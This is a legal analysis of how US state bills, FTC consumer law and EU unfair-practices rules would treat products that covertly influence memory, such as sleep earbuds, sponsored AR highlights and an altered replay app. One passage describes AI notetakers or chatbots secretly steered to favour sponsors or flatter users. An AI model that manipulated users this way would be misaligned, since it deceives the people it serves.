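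On the narrow reading, the ban does not cover the earbuds, even if all night they secretly strengthen memories chosen by an advertiser. Their speakers run on electricity, but the ear receives sound, which is moving air and so neither electrical nor optical.

On the broad reading, the state would still have to show that the earbuds bypassed a decision. In the nap experiment by Ai and colleagues, people chose their snacks after waking up, presumably with awareness and intention. An earbud maker could argue that its customers do the same in the supermarket. The state's better argument is that the company bypassed an earlier decision, whether to accept the influence at all, because someone who was not asked before falling asleep had no chance to make that decision.

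For the earbuds with undisclosed advertising, the data rules would be easier to enforce than a ban on bypassing conscious decisions. If the earbuds count as an interface, the Vermont bill requires the company to give written notice of how it will use the neural data and then get written consent. A notice that mentioned only better sleep would breach this requirement by omitting the use of brain signals to time advertisers' sounds. Proving the breach would not require classifying the stimulus or adopting a theory of how people make decisions.

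Both bills arguably cover the earbuds even if the maker discloses what they do, but Vermont's would allow them with written consent to every category of action. A customer who reads a plain explanation and keeps using the earbuds has not necessarily given that consent, though the company could solve this with a signed form. The bill doesn't make clear what counts as a category. Sounds for deeper sleep and sounds for advertisers are presumably separate categories, but each advertiser might also need its own. In Minnesota, a consent form would not help because the earbuds are not a medical procedure.

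Both versions of the glasses fall outside the bans, even though light from a display is an optical stimulus in the ordinary sense of the words. The drafters may well have meant light aimed at brain cells, as in the laser experiments on memory that Ienca and Andorno discuss. The glasses have no neural sensors, so nobody operates them by brain activity, and they have no direct connection to the nervous system.

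The answer would change if the glasses had an EEG sensor that let the wearer open menus by thought. They would then arguably be an interface, and they already apply light. The dispute would then be about awareness, because the wearer sees the highlight but doesn't know its purpose, and the definition leaves open whether seeing it is enough. Adding Meta's wristband, which reads muscle signals, probably would not have the same effect.

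Like the glasses, the replay app is not covered because its headset has no neural sensors. Even if the headset had them, Vermont's ban might not apply, because the app's developer may not manufacture any device.

The bans also miss some direct stimulation, even though their definition of a bypass seems to describe direct stimulation best. For example, a headband that sends a weak current through a sleeper's scalp applies an electrical stimulus to someone who is unaware of it. But if the headband doesn't read brain activity, its user can't interact with a computer through that activity, so the headband is not an interface and the ban does not apply. The wording fits only devices that both read the brain and act on it.

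### The case for Minnesota's model

Mathew Yaeger, a law student at the University of Colorado, gives the fullest defence of this approach in *To Use Your Brain, First Accept the Terms and Conditions*. Yaeger argues that neural data laws like Colorado's and California's do nothing about devices that change brain activity. Federal agencies leave the same gap. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, examines whether a device is physically safe and works, and may not regulate a wellness product at all. The FTC mostly acts after harm has occurred. Minnesota's bill would protect a person's autonomy as well as their information, through a prohibition instead of another privacy notice.

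As evidence of the danger, Yaeger cites experiments that predicted people's choices up to eleven seconds before they were aware of choosing, and others in which brain stimulation altered moral judgments and financial decisions. A system that combined the two could in principle influence a choice before the person knew they were making it, so a warning label would give little protection. But predicting a choice is very different from controlling it, and Yaeger accepts that both techniques are still used only in research. The argument is more useful as a reason to legislate early than as a description of current products.

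Yaeger also thinks the bill needs substantial changes. It contains no technical standard for detecting a bypass, so companies could not tell whether their safeguards were adequate, and courts would have no benchmark for judging them. It does not require any agency to check devices before something goes wrong. Some interfaces may also have to read brain signals to display a consent form, which means they would collect data before the user had consented. And a doctor treating someone with a device that affects thinking would need a way to show that the device had not influenced the patient's consent.

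These fixes would make the ban easier to enforce against the devices it covers, but they would not extend it to the glasses or the replay app, or settle whether sound counts. For products that influence memory, those are bigger problems than the missing technical standards.

The ban also raises constitutional problems. Federal law prevents states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones, which could defeat the ban for devices with both medical and consumer uses. Courts have also struck down state internet laws that interfere with interstate commerce. On free speech, Yaeger points to *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court overturned Vermont's restrictions on sharing prescription data. That precedent mainly threatens the rules on sharing neural data, but Yaeger thinks courts might treat such intimate data differently.

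Free speech is also a good reason to keep the ban narrow. Pictures and words usually carry a message and an electric current doesn't, so a ban on influencing people through what they see and hear would invite a much stronger First Amendment challenge. The European Union's AI Act goes further and prohibits some subliminal techniques even when no brain device is involved. An American legislature that wanted to cover the earbuds could take a smaller step by keeping the requirement that the device read brain signals and dropping the limit on stimuli. The ban would then cover sounds timed to a sleeper's brain waves, but not billboards, shop music or the glasses.

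### Why Vermont removed the ban

The House Committee on Health Care first went through H.814 on February 20, 2026, and several members said they found it hard to follow. The Neurorights Foundation sent two witnesses. Its medical director, Pauzauskie (2026), called the new chapter on neurological rights "historic" in written testimony. Its legal adviser, Ashley Collins, supported regulation but advised against including cognitive liberty, because no treaty recognises it and it has no agreed definition.

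Five days later, Cina told the committee that two weeks was too little time to hear enough testimony on the bill's regulatory parts. Mental-health chatbots would go into a separate bill, and the rules on neurotechnology would be left for study. Lack of time is the main reason for waiting in the committee's record, though there were other arguments.

Josiah Raiche, Vermont's chief data and AI officer, told the same hearing that companies can already read signals from the brain, but that putting information into it is a long way off and may never be possible. He recommended protecting neural data as health data now and waiting to regulate industries that don't yet exist.

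Raiche was right about putting information directly into the brain, but technology can influence people in other ways. Cina, the bill's sponsor, mentioned hidden messages in images and sounds meant to induce particular brain waves. Raiche knew of nobody combining such methods with neural data on social media, and doubted that the technology was precise enough to convey anything specific. NextSense had launched its earbuds 16 days earlier, and the home study by Salfi and colleagues had already used sounds during sleep to strengthen particular memories. The bill's definition of a bypass covered only electricity and light, even though Cina was worried about sound.

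The Vermont Medical Society objected that the bill was too broad. In testimony for the society on February 27, Winters (2026) warned that it could require extra consent forms for routine EEG tests and delay emergency care for seizures or strokes. The bill also required companies to destroy a person's neural data within ten days of the person withdrawing consent, but the law requires doctors to keep medical records for set periods.

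Any clinic that used brain-computer interfaces would have faced a real conflict over records. The objection is weaker for ordinary tests, because the consent and destruction rules applied only to data from an interface, and a patient having an EEG is not operating a computer. A one-line exemption for medical care would have solved most of the problem. Cina had already announced the plan to drop the rules two days before Winters testified.

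On March 10, the Vermont House Committee on Health Care (2026) took up an amendment that replaced the entire bill. The amendment kept a list of rights and the study, but deleted the definitions, the ban, the consent rules and the penalties. It also replaced cognitive liberty with a right to nondiscrimination in neurotechnology, in line with the Foundation's advice. According to the Vermont General Assembly's schedule, the committee heard from the attorney general's office that afternoon before turning to the vote.

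Removing the definitions greatly strengthened the other objection, vagueness. On April 9, Barnard (2026), the Medical Society's executive director, asked a Senate committee what "neurotechnology" and "freedom of thought" meant, and which decisions a person had a right to change. Without definitions, the rights could apply to hospital brain scans, which federal health privacy law already covers. Barnard asked the senators to delete the rights, or at least limit them to unregulated consumer products, but they did neither. VTDigger reports that when Cina presented the bill to the same committee, he put in a pair of AirPods and predicted that such earbuds would very soon link with the brain.

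### What Act 101 does

Vermont's governor signed the bill on May 18, 2026, and it took effect immediately as Act 101. In it, the General Assembly recognises six rights: to mental and neural data privacy; to freedom of thought; to nondiscrimination in neurotechnology; to change one's decisions about neurotechnology; to protection from neurotechnological interventions of the mind and from unauthorised access to or manipulation of one's brain activity; and to protection from unauthorised neurotechnological changes to mental functions "critical to personality". The act defines none of these terms, imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties.

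The right against manipulation is now broader on paper than the ban was, because it applies regardless of the kind of stimulus or whether anyone operates the device by brain activity. Read literally, it covers the undisclosed earbuds and might extend to the glasses, since anything a person sees changes their brain activity. But no company has a duty to respect this right, so it does little for customers. Barnard asked whether someone could still seek a court order or a declaration that a violation had occurred, and the act does not specify. Vermont's separate privacy statute, S.71, is likely to matter more for the earbuds once it takes effect in 2028.

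The act leaves the difficult drafting to the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, which must report by January 15, 2027. Under the March amendment, the council would have recommended protections for neurological rights. Under the final act, it will also propose definitions. One of its new members will come from the Vermont Medical Society, which will give the medical profession, which objected to the bill, a say in the next version.

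The council may not get far by January, because the same report must also cover health insurance, the use of AI by regulated professions, education and public finance. Raiche warned in February that this was a lot for one report and suggested spreading the work over two years. Barnard said the council usually reviews AI in state government and asked whether its new task extended to private businesses. If the council proposes a definition of manipulation, it will have to decide whether the definition includes influence through sound and whether it requires that the device read the brain. Those choices will determine whether a future ban would cover products like the earbuds.

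## Deception and unfairness under United States consumer law

Without a ban like the one Vermont dropped, American regulators have to use general consumer law, which does not mention the brain. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive or unfair practices. The rule against deception covers all three test cases when the maker does not disclose what the product does. The rule against unfairness could go further, because it does not depend on what buyers believe, but nobody has settled whether a changed memory counts as an injury.

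### What makes a practice deceptive

Congress did not define "deceptive" in Section 5. The usual definition comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a House committee. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do about the product. The FTC does not have to show that the practice fooled anyone or cost anyone money. It treats injury and materiality as the same concept, because it considers consumers injured if they would have chosen differently had they known the truth.

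This makes deception fairly easy to prove in cases about memory. To act against the earbud maker, the FTC would only have to show that customers would have wanted to know about the advertisers, not that any customer's memory had changed.

Sellers can also deceive people by omitting information, but only if that information is needed to keep a claim or a reasonable belief from being misleading. In the undisclosed version of the earbud case, the maker says that the earbuds read brain signals and play sounds to improve sleep. That is true, but it leads customers to assume that all the sounds are there to help them sleep. The FTC presumes that information about a product's purpose is material, along with anything the seller knew an ordinary customer would need to evaluate the product. A company that sells advertisers access to its customers while they sleep could hardly argue that the customers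 wouldn't care, so the rule on omissions covers the undisclosed earbuds.

The maker of the glasses has a slightly better defence. It promised "useful information", which is vague, and the FTC generally leaves subjective claims alone. But dimming a competitor's cereal box does not add information. The FTC has also found it deceptive for sales representatives to misrepresent why they are contacting someone, and a paid highlight that passes for help is similar. In a policy on advertisements that look like something else, the FTC (2016) took the view that a misleading format can be deceptive even if every claim about the product is true, so glasses that do not disclose paid highlights are also covered.

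The glasses, though, mainly hide who paid for the highlights. If each one were labeled "sponsored", the wearer would no longer be misled about its source, but it would presumably affect memory just as much.

In the replay case, the claim "the app replays recorded events" is literally true but implies that the events appear as the camera recorded them. Accuracy is a central characteristic of a replay app, so the FTC would presume that it matters to users. The altered memory doesn't have to lead to a purchase, because the user has already decided to buy or use the app. An outline of FTC law by the advertisers' trade association ANA (2025) describes the test as whether a claim is material to a decision to buy or use the product. On that reading, an app that alters replays without disclosing it is covered even if it is free.

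A maker that said nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. In 1984 the FTC decided a case about International Harvester tractors that had fuel caps that could blow off and spray hot fuel on the driver. The FTC found the company's failure to warn owners adequately unfair but not deceptive, because the company had made no claim that was misleading without the warning.

Sections 12 and 15 of the FTC Act set a stricter rule for advertisements for foods, drugs, cosmetics and devices, which can be false because they omit material facts about what may result from using the product. Earbuds sold to deepen sleep arguably meet the act's definition of a device, which includes instruments intended to affect a function of the body. If so, the maker's advertisements would have to disclose any effect on memory that buyers would care about. Ordinary glasses and replay software probably fall outside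 this rule.

### Whether disclosure cures the deception

A maker that explains everything plainly no longer misleads anyone about what the product does, but the timing of the explanation could still be a problem. In the disclosed version, customers learn the truth before first use, which might be during set-up, after they have paid. The FTC warned in its 1983 letter that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later. A company whose box promises better sleep would therefore be safer explaining the advertisers' role there too.

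The FTC considers that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline, or a routine disclaimer to cure a deceptive message. It looks at the overall impression on the people the seller is targeting. For an app that replays scenes with a dead parent, the FTC would consider how a reasonable grieving person would understand the message.

The rule against deception does not cover any of the three products if the explanation is clear and comes before the sale. This limits how well the rule can protect memory. A clear explanation gives people a fair chance to refuse the product, but it probably does little to protect the memories of those who use it, as the experiment on edited photographs suggests.

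### What makes a practice unfair

The FTC once had a much looser idea of unfairness, under which it considered whether a practice injured consumers, violated public policy or was unethical. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programmes. A *Washington Post* editorial mocked it as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers, a history that Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) retells as a warning. In a letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) made injury the main test, and Congress wrote the narrower standard into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

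- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC can no longer call a practice unfair simply because tampering with someone's memory is wrong. Under the 1994 statute, it may consider public policy as evidence but not as the primary basis for a decision. The FTC also said in 1980 that it would give weight only to widely shared policies, not to the decision of a single state, so Vermont's newly recognised right against manipulation of brain activity would give little support to a finding of unfairness.

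### Is an altered memory a substantial injury?

The FTC expected most substantial injuries to involve money, and some to involve health or safety. It excluded trivial and speculative harms, but said that a small harm to many people can be substantial, as can a significant risk of concrete harm.

The earbuds could cause both kinds of injury. In the nap experiment by Ai and colleagues, hearing a snack's name made people willing to pay a little more for it, which would add up across millions of customers. But someone who pays slightly more for a snack they now like slightly better is not obviously harmed, and successful advertising often has the same effect. Lost sleep is a firmer basis for finding injury. Salfi and colleagues report home trials in which the sounds woke people up, and the FTC could treat a product that did this every night as a health problem.

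The evidence that the glasses have a lasting effect on memory is so weak that a court might call the injury speculative. The FTC would do better to argue that wearers overlooked cheaper products because the glasses had dimmed them. That is a financial loss, and the FTC could argue it without proving an effect on memory.

The replay case is the hardest because no money changes hands. The 1980 letter states that "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A note to the letter allows for an exception in an extreme case where the FTC could clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and cites as a comparison the federal ban on harassing late-night phone calls by debt collectors.

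A false memory does not fit neatly into this category, since the person may feel perfectly well, or even better if the app has made their childhood look happier than it was. They have lost an accurate record of their own life, but consumer law has no established way to put a value on that. The better argument is that a false memory can lead to concrete harms. Someone could fall out with a brother over an insult that the software invented, or give false testimony in court. The FTC would still need evidence that the app made such harms likely.

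In practice, the FTC has brought cases over harms other than financial loss. In 2012 it charged the software firm DesignerWare and several rent-to-own companies over programs on rented computers that secretly photographed people in their homes. In 2022 it alleged that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default, which exposed children and teenagers to bullying and harassment. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the injuries were substantial. Still, they suggest that the agency would not rule out the replay case just because the user lost no money.

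### Can users avoid an influence they do not notice?

In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court gave the usual test for whether consumers can avoid an injury. They can avoid it beforehand if they have reason to expect it and a way to prevent it, and they can limit the damage afterwards if they know how. In the undisclosed cases they can do neither, because a sleeping customer cannot object to a sound and, the next day, cannot tell a strengthened memory from an ordinary one.

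A company might reply that people could avoid harm by reading independent reviews or taking the glasses off. The FTC addressed this kind of argument in 1980. It accepted that buyers could in a sense avoid any injury by hiring experts to test products, but thought this was too expensive to expect of them.

This argument could also cover supermarkets, which influence shoppers without their noticing. Consumers may well be unable to avoid an influence they do not notice, but the FTC must also prove substantial injury and weigh it against the benefits, and those two requirements distinguish the earbuds from the supermarket.

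The benefit the earbud maker would cite, better sleep, does not depend on the disputed practice, because the company could play the sleep sounds without the advertisers' sounds. A lower price might count as a benefit, since the FTC accepts that a practice with some drawbacks can also make a product cheaper. The FTC also considers the burdens of any remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. Undisclosed advertising would probably still fail this test, because customers who don't know about the influence cannot decide whether a discount is worth it.

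Disclosure would normally defeat a claim of unfairness, because a customer who knows what the earbuds do can decline to buy them. There may be an exception for people whom sellers can easily pressure. The 1980 letter gives the example of fraudulent cures promoted to seriously ill cancer patients. The FTC banned those advertisements outright, instead of requiring fuller disclosure, because the patients were especially susceptible. An app that offered altered replays to people with early dementia might call for the same treatment.

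| Condition | Earbuds | Glasses | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads reasonable consumers if undisclosed | Yes, about the purpose of the sounds | Yes, about why objects stand out | Yes, about the accuracy of the replay |
| Material to their choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial injury | Arguable: lost sleep, small changes in spending | Weak: overlooked cheaper products | Arguable: consequences of a false memory |
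| Unavoidable if undisclosed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits do not outweigh injury | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Undisclosed version: deception | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Undisclosed version: unfairness | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Arguably covered |
| Disclosed before sale: deception | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Disclosed before sale: unfairness | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, except arguably for vulnerable users |

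### Claims by consumers under state law

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a customer who wants compensation has to use a state statute. Many states copied the federal wording but not all of the later limits. North Carolina's Section 75-1.1 is an example. Sawchak (2012) complained that the state's courts still judged unfairness by a list of adjectives and usually could not explain why a practice met them. Sawchak wanted the courts to add a requirement that consumers could not have avoided the injury. The looser test would help a user of the replay app, because a court might find secret changes to family recordings unethical whether or not the user could have avoided them. A successful plaintiff in North Carolina also receives three times their damages.

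The bigger obstacle for consumers is usually the kind of loss they must show. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Someone who bought the earbuds but wouldn't have if they had known about the advertisers can probably meet this requirement. Someone who used a free replay app probably can't, however badly it distorted their memory.

New York's deceptive-practices law is more promising. It lets an injured person recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, and the state's highest court has held that the injury need not be financial. The same court held in *Small v. Lorillard* (1999), a case brought by smokers, that deception alone is not an injury. A false memory is a further effect of the deception, so it might qualify, but a plaintiff would have to prove that the app caused it. This would be difficult for one person with no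 comparison group, and a $50 award would not cover the cost of expert witnesses.

### Cases about products that promise better memory

The FTC's best-known cases about memory concern products that allegedly helped it less than advertised. In January 2016 Lumos Labs, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games, agreed to pay $2 million to settle charges of deceptive advertising. According to the FTC, the company had claimed without adequate evidence that its games would help people perform better at work and school and delay memory loss in old age. The order imposed a $50 million judgment, suspended most of it because of the company's finances, and required good scientific evidence for any similar claims in future.

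The case about Prevagen, a supplement based on a protein first found in jellyfish, took much longer. The FTC and New York's attorney general sued its maker, Quincy Bioscience, in 2017 over claims that Prevagen improved memory. The company had tested it on 218 people and found no significant difference from a placebo overall, but advertised results from smaller subgroups. A jury found partly against the company in 2024, and that December a federal judge ordered it to stop making the disputed memory claims.

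In both cases the FTC challenged what the seller claimed about cognition. It did not allege that Lumosity or Prevagen had worsened anyone's memory, and it would have had little to object to if the products had worked as advertised. More recent AI cases also concerned sellers' claims. The FTC acted against DoNotPay for comparing its "robot lawyer" to a human professional, and against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text.

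These precedents are more relevant to earbuds on sale today than to the invented earbuds in the test case. NextSense links slow waves to memory, but its own testing did not measure memory. If the FTC thought customers took this link as a promise that Smartbuds would improve their memory, it could demand evidence about Smartbuds themselves. A company whose sounds did strengthen memories could meet that demand, even if an advertiser had chosen which memories to strengthen.

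### Cases about interfaces and attention

Dark patterns are interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. Cases about them come closer to policing influence. In the largest, filed in 2023, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and deliberately making it difficult to cancel. Customers had to get through four pages to leave, a process that Amazon employees called "Iliad" after Homer's epic. Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to give customers a clear button for declining Prime.

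In a case separate from the one about chat settings, Epic Games agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over Fortnite's purchase screens. The FTC alleged that confusing button layouts led players to buy things by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode.

Both companies allegedly used design to influence behaviour, often without people noticing. But the injury in each case was an unwanted charge, which appears on a credit card statement, so the FTC did not have to establish what had happened in anyone's mind. If an advertiser plays a sound that makes a customer prefer one snack to another, there is no such record of the effect, and the customer intends to make the purchase.

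The size of the Amazon settlement is also a poor guide to what an earbud maker would face. Much of the FTC's leverage came from the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a separate law on online subscriptions that allows civil penalties. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the agency has been unable to go straight to court for refunds over a breach of Section 5 alone. A first offence involving memory would most likely end in an order to stop the practice.

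No well-known case has treated a change in what people remember as the injury. An obvious opportunity arose in 2014, when researchers at Facebook and Cornell University reported that the company had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to test whether this would change their emotions. The alterations changed them very slightly. A privacy group complained to the FTC that the experiment was deceptive and unfair, but the agency took no public action.

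State attorneys general have come closer, using consumer-protection law to challenge an effect on attention. In October 2023, 33 of them jointly sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them compulsively and had misled the public about the risks. The case concerns children, repeated use over years and serious harm to mental health, so it would be a weak precedent for a claim that an adult remembers a product's packaging too well.

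The FTC's advertising guide for small businesses says that embedding subliminal messages in ads would be deceptive if they could affect consumers' behaviour, but adds that most experts think such messages don't work. Sounds played during sleep do seem to work, at least in experiments, so there is less reason to treat hidden influence through the earbuds as hypothetical.

### The MIND Act

In April 2025 three Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell, Chuck Schumer and Ed Markey, asked the FTC to use Section 5 to investigate neurotechnology companies. Their letter, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Call on FTC to Protect Consumers' Neural Data*, mostly concerned the collection and sale of brain data. The senators received no response, according to *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans' Brain Data*, the committee's announcement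 of the bill they introduced next.

The U.S. Senate's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025) would give the FTC a year and authorise $10 million to study neural data and report to Congress on what new powers the government needs. It would not prohibit anything that companies do. The FTC would have to examine whether companies could use neural data for unfair, deceptive or coercive practices, and how far its existing powers reach. It would also have to recommend which uses should be illegal even with the person's consent. The bill mentions "neuromarketing and behavioral shaping". After the report, the White House would write rules on neurotechnology for federal agencies, but these would not apply to private companies.

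The study would be broader than most state neural data laws because it would also cover "other related data", such as eye movements, voice and sleep patterns, that can be used to infer a mental state. It would clearly cover the earbuds, as well as glasses that tracked the wearer's gaze. The glasses in the test case collect no such data, but the bill's definition of neurotechnology, read literally, might still include them because it covers any device that alters the nervous system in order to influence it. The replay app might also be covered for the same reason.

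The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and was still there in 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview*. Davis Wright Tremaine did not expect it to advance in an election year. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

The FTC could study the subject without a new law, but in 2026 it does not seem to have brought a case or issued a statement specifically about neurotechnology or immersive products. Antonopoulos wrote in November, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, that Section 5 can cover the collection, use and sharing of neural data. But the FTC applies its tests case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the agency has also withdrawn a Biden-era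 policy requiring health apps and smart devices to warn users about breaches of their medical data.

### The FTC's proposal on steering AI

The FTC has been more active on AI. Ruberry (2026) reported on September 30 that the agency would investigate companies including OpenAI and Anthropic for potential consumer harms. A July proposal is more relevant to memory. The FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. President Trump had ordered the statement, partly to challenge state laws such as Colorado's AI act.

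The legal theory covers more than ideological objectives. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC objects to designing a system to pursue any undisclosed objective that conflicts with users' reasonable expectations. The company's motive makes no difference, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The earlier AI cases were about advertising claims, whereas this theory applies to product design.

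An AI notetaker that gave a sponsor's product extra space in its meeting summaries would fit the theory well. An agreeable chatbot like the one in the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues might also fit, if a company made it agreeable to keep customers talking. A notetaker that made mistakes would generally not raise the same concern, even though its summary could also give someone who reread it a month later a false memory. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from errors due to the limits of the technology.

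A company could avoid liability by telling users about its other objectives. The FTC would want the disclosure to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so putting it in the terms of service would not suffice. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) adds that companies should repeat the disclosure. The comment period on the proposed policy closed on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as processing the responses. Even a final policy statement would only announce how the FTC interprets Section 5, and a court could disagree.

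### The free-speech objection

The proposal has drawn strong First Amendment objections, most of which would also apply to rules about what people see in glasses or headsets. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), three groups that usually support action against deceptive technology companies, asked the FTC to withdraw it, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court gave video games full protection, although companies sell them and players interact with them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's choices about what to display, and how, as protected expression. Users also have a right to receive information, even if the government considers it false.

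On this view, choosing what to highlight in someone's glasses is like choosing what to put on a front page, and an altered replay is like a film based on real events. The three groups accept that the FTC can police a company's billing, data practices and marketing claims, but deny that it can regulate what the product communicates. Techdirt points out that the FTC once agreed, declining in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself.

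The usual reply is that commercial manipulation is misleading speech, conduct, or both. The First Amendment protects advertising less than other speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), misleading advertising has no protection, and the government can restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A paid highlight on a cereal box is very probably advertising, and it misleads the wearer about why the box stands out. To act against it, the FTC would only have to establish that someone paid, not decide what is accurate or balanced. Having to make that decision is the most serious problem with the FTC's AI proposal.

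The argument about conduct is strongest for the earbuds. Courts allow laws aimed at conduct to burden speech incidentally, and playing sounds to a sleeping person is unlike most communication because the sleeper cannot consider the message, disagree with it or stop listening. The sleeper also has little use for a right to receive it. The company would answer that a brand name is speech even when the listener is asleep, and that it affects the sleeper only because the sleeper knows what it means. No court seems to have decided the question.

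Disclosure makes the glasses much harder to regulate. Once the wearer knows about the sponsor, the highlight is truthful advertising, and a government would need evidence of harm to ban it. There is hardly any evidence so far that such highlights change what people remember. Altered replays do not propose a purchase, so a court would probably give them the same protection as films and games. The FTC could still punish the company for selling them as faithful recordings.

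## Distorted consumer decisions under European Union law

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive asks whether a practice is likely to change a consumer's decision, and it does not require an injury. This removes one obstacle the FTC would face in a case about altered memories. But the decision has to concern a product, which is easy to show if the altered memory is of a sponsor's cereal and much harder if it is of a birthday party.

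On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal, so the directive still governs any case that arises today.

### When a practice is unfair

The directive applies to commercial practices, which include anything a trader does or leaves out in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the directive a "general safety net". The directive applies before, during and after a transaction, and it covers companies outside the EU that target consumers inside it. An American company that sells earbuds in Germany therefore has to comply, and the rules cover what the earbuds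 play at night months after the sale.

Under the general test, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. First, it must be contrary to professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith. Second, it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour with regard to the product, or be likely to. A trader distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing them to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

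More specific rules cover misleading and aggressive practices. A trader misleads by omission if it leaves out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or hides the commercial purpose of a practice. The omission must also be likely to change a transactional decision. This rule is easier to use than the general test because an authority that proves a practice misleading does not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

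The rule on aggressive practices probably offers little protection against technologies that influence memory. It covers harassment, coercion and "undue influence", which means using a position of power over consumers to put pressure on them. People feel no pressure when they are influenced in their sleep, or when their glasses dim a competitor's products without their noticing.

An annex to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect. One is showing paid results in response to an online search without clearly disclosing the payment. This ban would arguably apply if someone asked their augmented-reality glasses to find breakfast cereal and the glasses brightened a sponsor's box without disclosing the sponsorship. It would not apply to a highlight the wearer hadn't asked for.

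### What counts as a transactional decision

A transactional decision is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it, dispose of it or exercise a contractual right over it. A decision not to act counts too. The EU's Court of Justice has read the definition broadly. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) concerned a supermarket's advertisement for a discounted laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The court held that the decision to enter the shop was itself a transactional decision.

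Authorities have also applied the directive where no money changes hands. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Facebook for presenting its service as free without making clear enough that it used people's data commercially. The Commission went further in its 2021 guidance by treating continued use of a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. But the guidance is not binding, and a court could decide that continuing to scroll is not a decision about a purchase.

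Even on the broadest reading, a transactional decision must concern a product. Deciding to forgive a brother, or to stop playing the piano after remembering a recital as worse than it was, does not qualify. The directive protects consumers' economic interests and leaves the health and safety aspects of products to other laws.

### The average and the vulnerable consumer

Courts judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This test is legal rather than statistical, so a court can apply it without a survey. It has long been open to the criticism that real people are less careful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's ability to decide, but a court must still find that the practice is likely to distort that consumer's behaviour.

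That ruling helps in cases about memory because a company can no longer argue that a careful shopper would, by definition, compare prices and ignore a faint feeling of familiarity with a brand. The people in the nap experiment by Ai and colleagues could hardly have corrected for sounds played while they slept, however careful they were.

If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group of people who are particularly vulnerable to it, courts assess it from the perspective of the average member of that group instead. The directive recognises vulnerability due to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", as long as the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect. An app that offers altered replays to people with dementia fits this wording. The wording fits recently bereaved people less well, since grief is not an infirmity and does not necessarily make anyone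 credulous.

### The earbuds and glasses under the directive

In the undisclosed version, the earbud maker hides the commercial purpose of some of its sounds. An authority can show an effect on the decision to buy the earbuds or on the later decision to buy the advertiser's product, and does not need to show both.

An effect on the purchase of the earbuds is much easier to prove than an effect on a later purchase, since many people would presumably buy something else if they knew about the advertisers. To rely on the later purchase, an authority would need to show that the sounds appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The effect in the nap experiment was small, so most choices would probably have been the same without the sounds. The authority can rely on the purchase of the earbuds instead, so the directive covers earbuds sold without disclosing the advertisers.

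The glasses with undisclosed sponsorship are covered for the same reason. The wearer mistakes a paid highlight for useful information, and picking up a cereal box is clearly a transactional decision. An authority would have to prove only that the hidden sponsorship was likely to affect what people bought, not that anyone remembered the product better.

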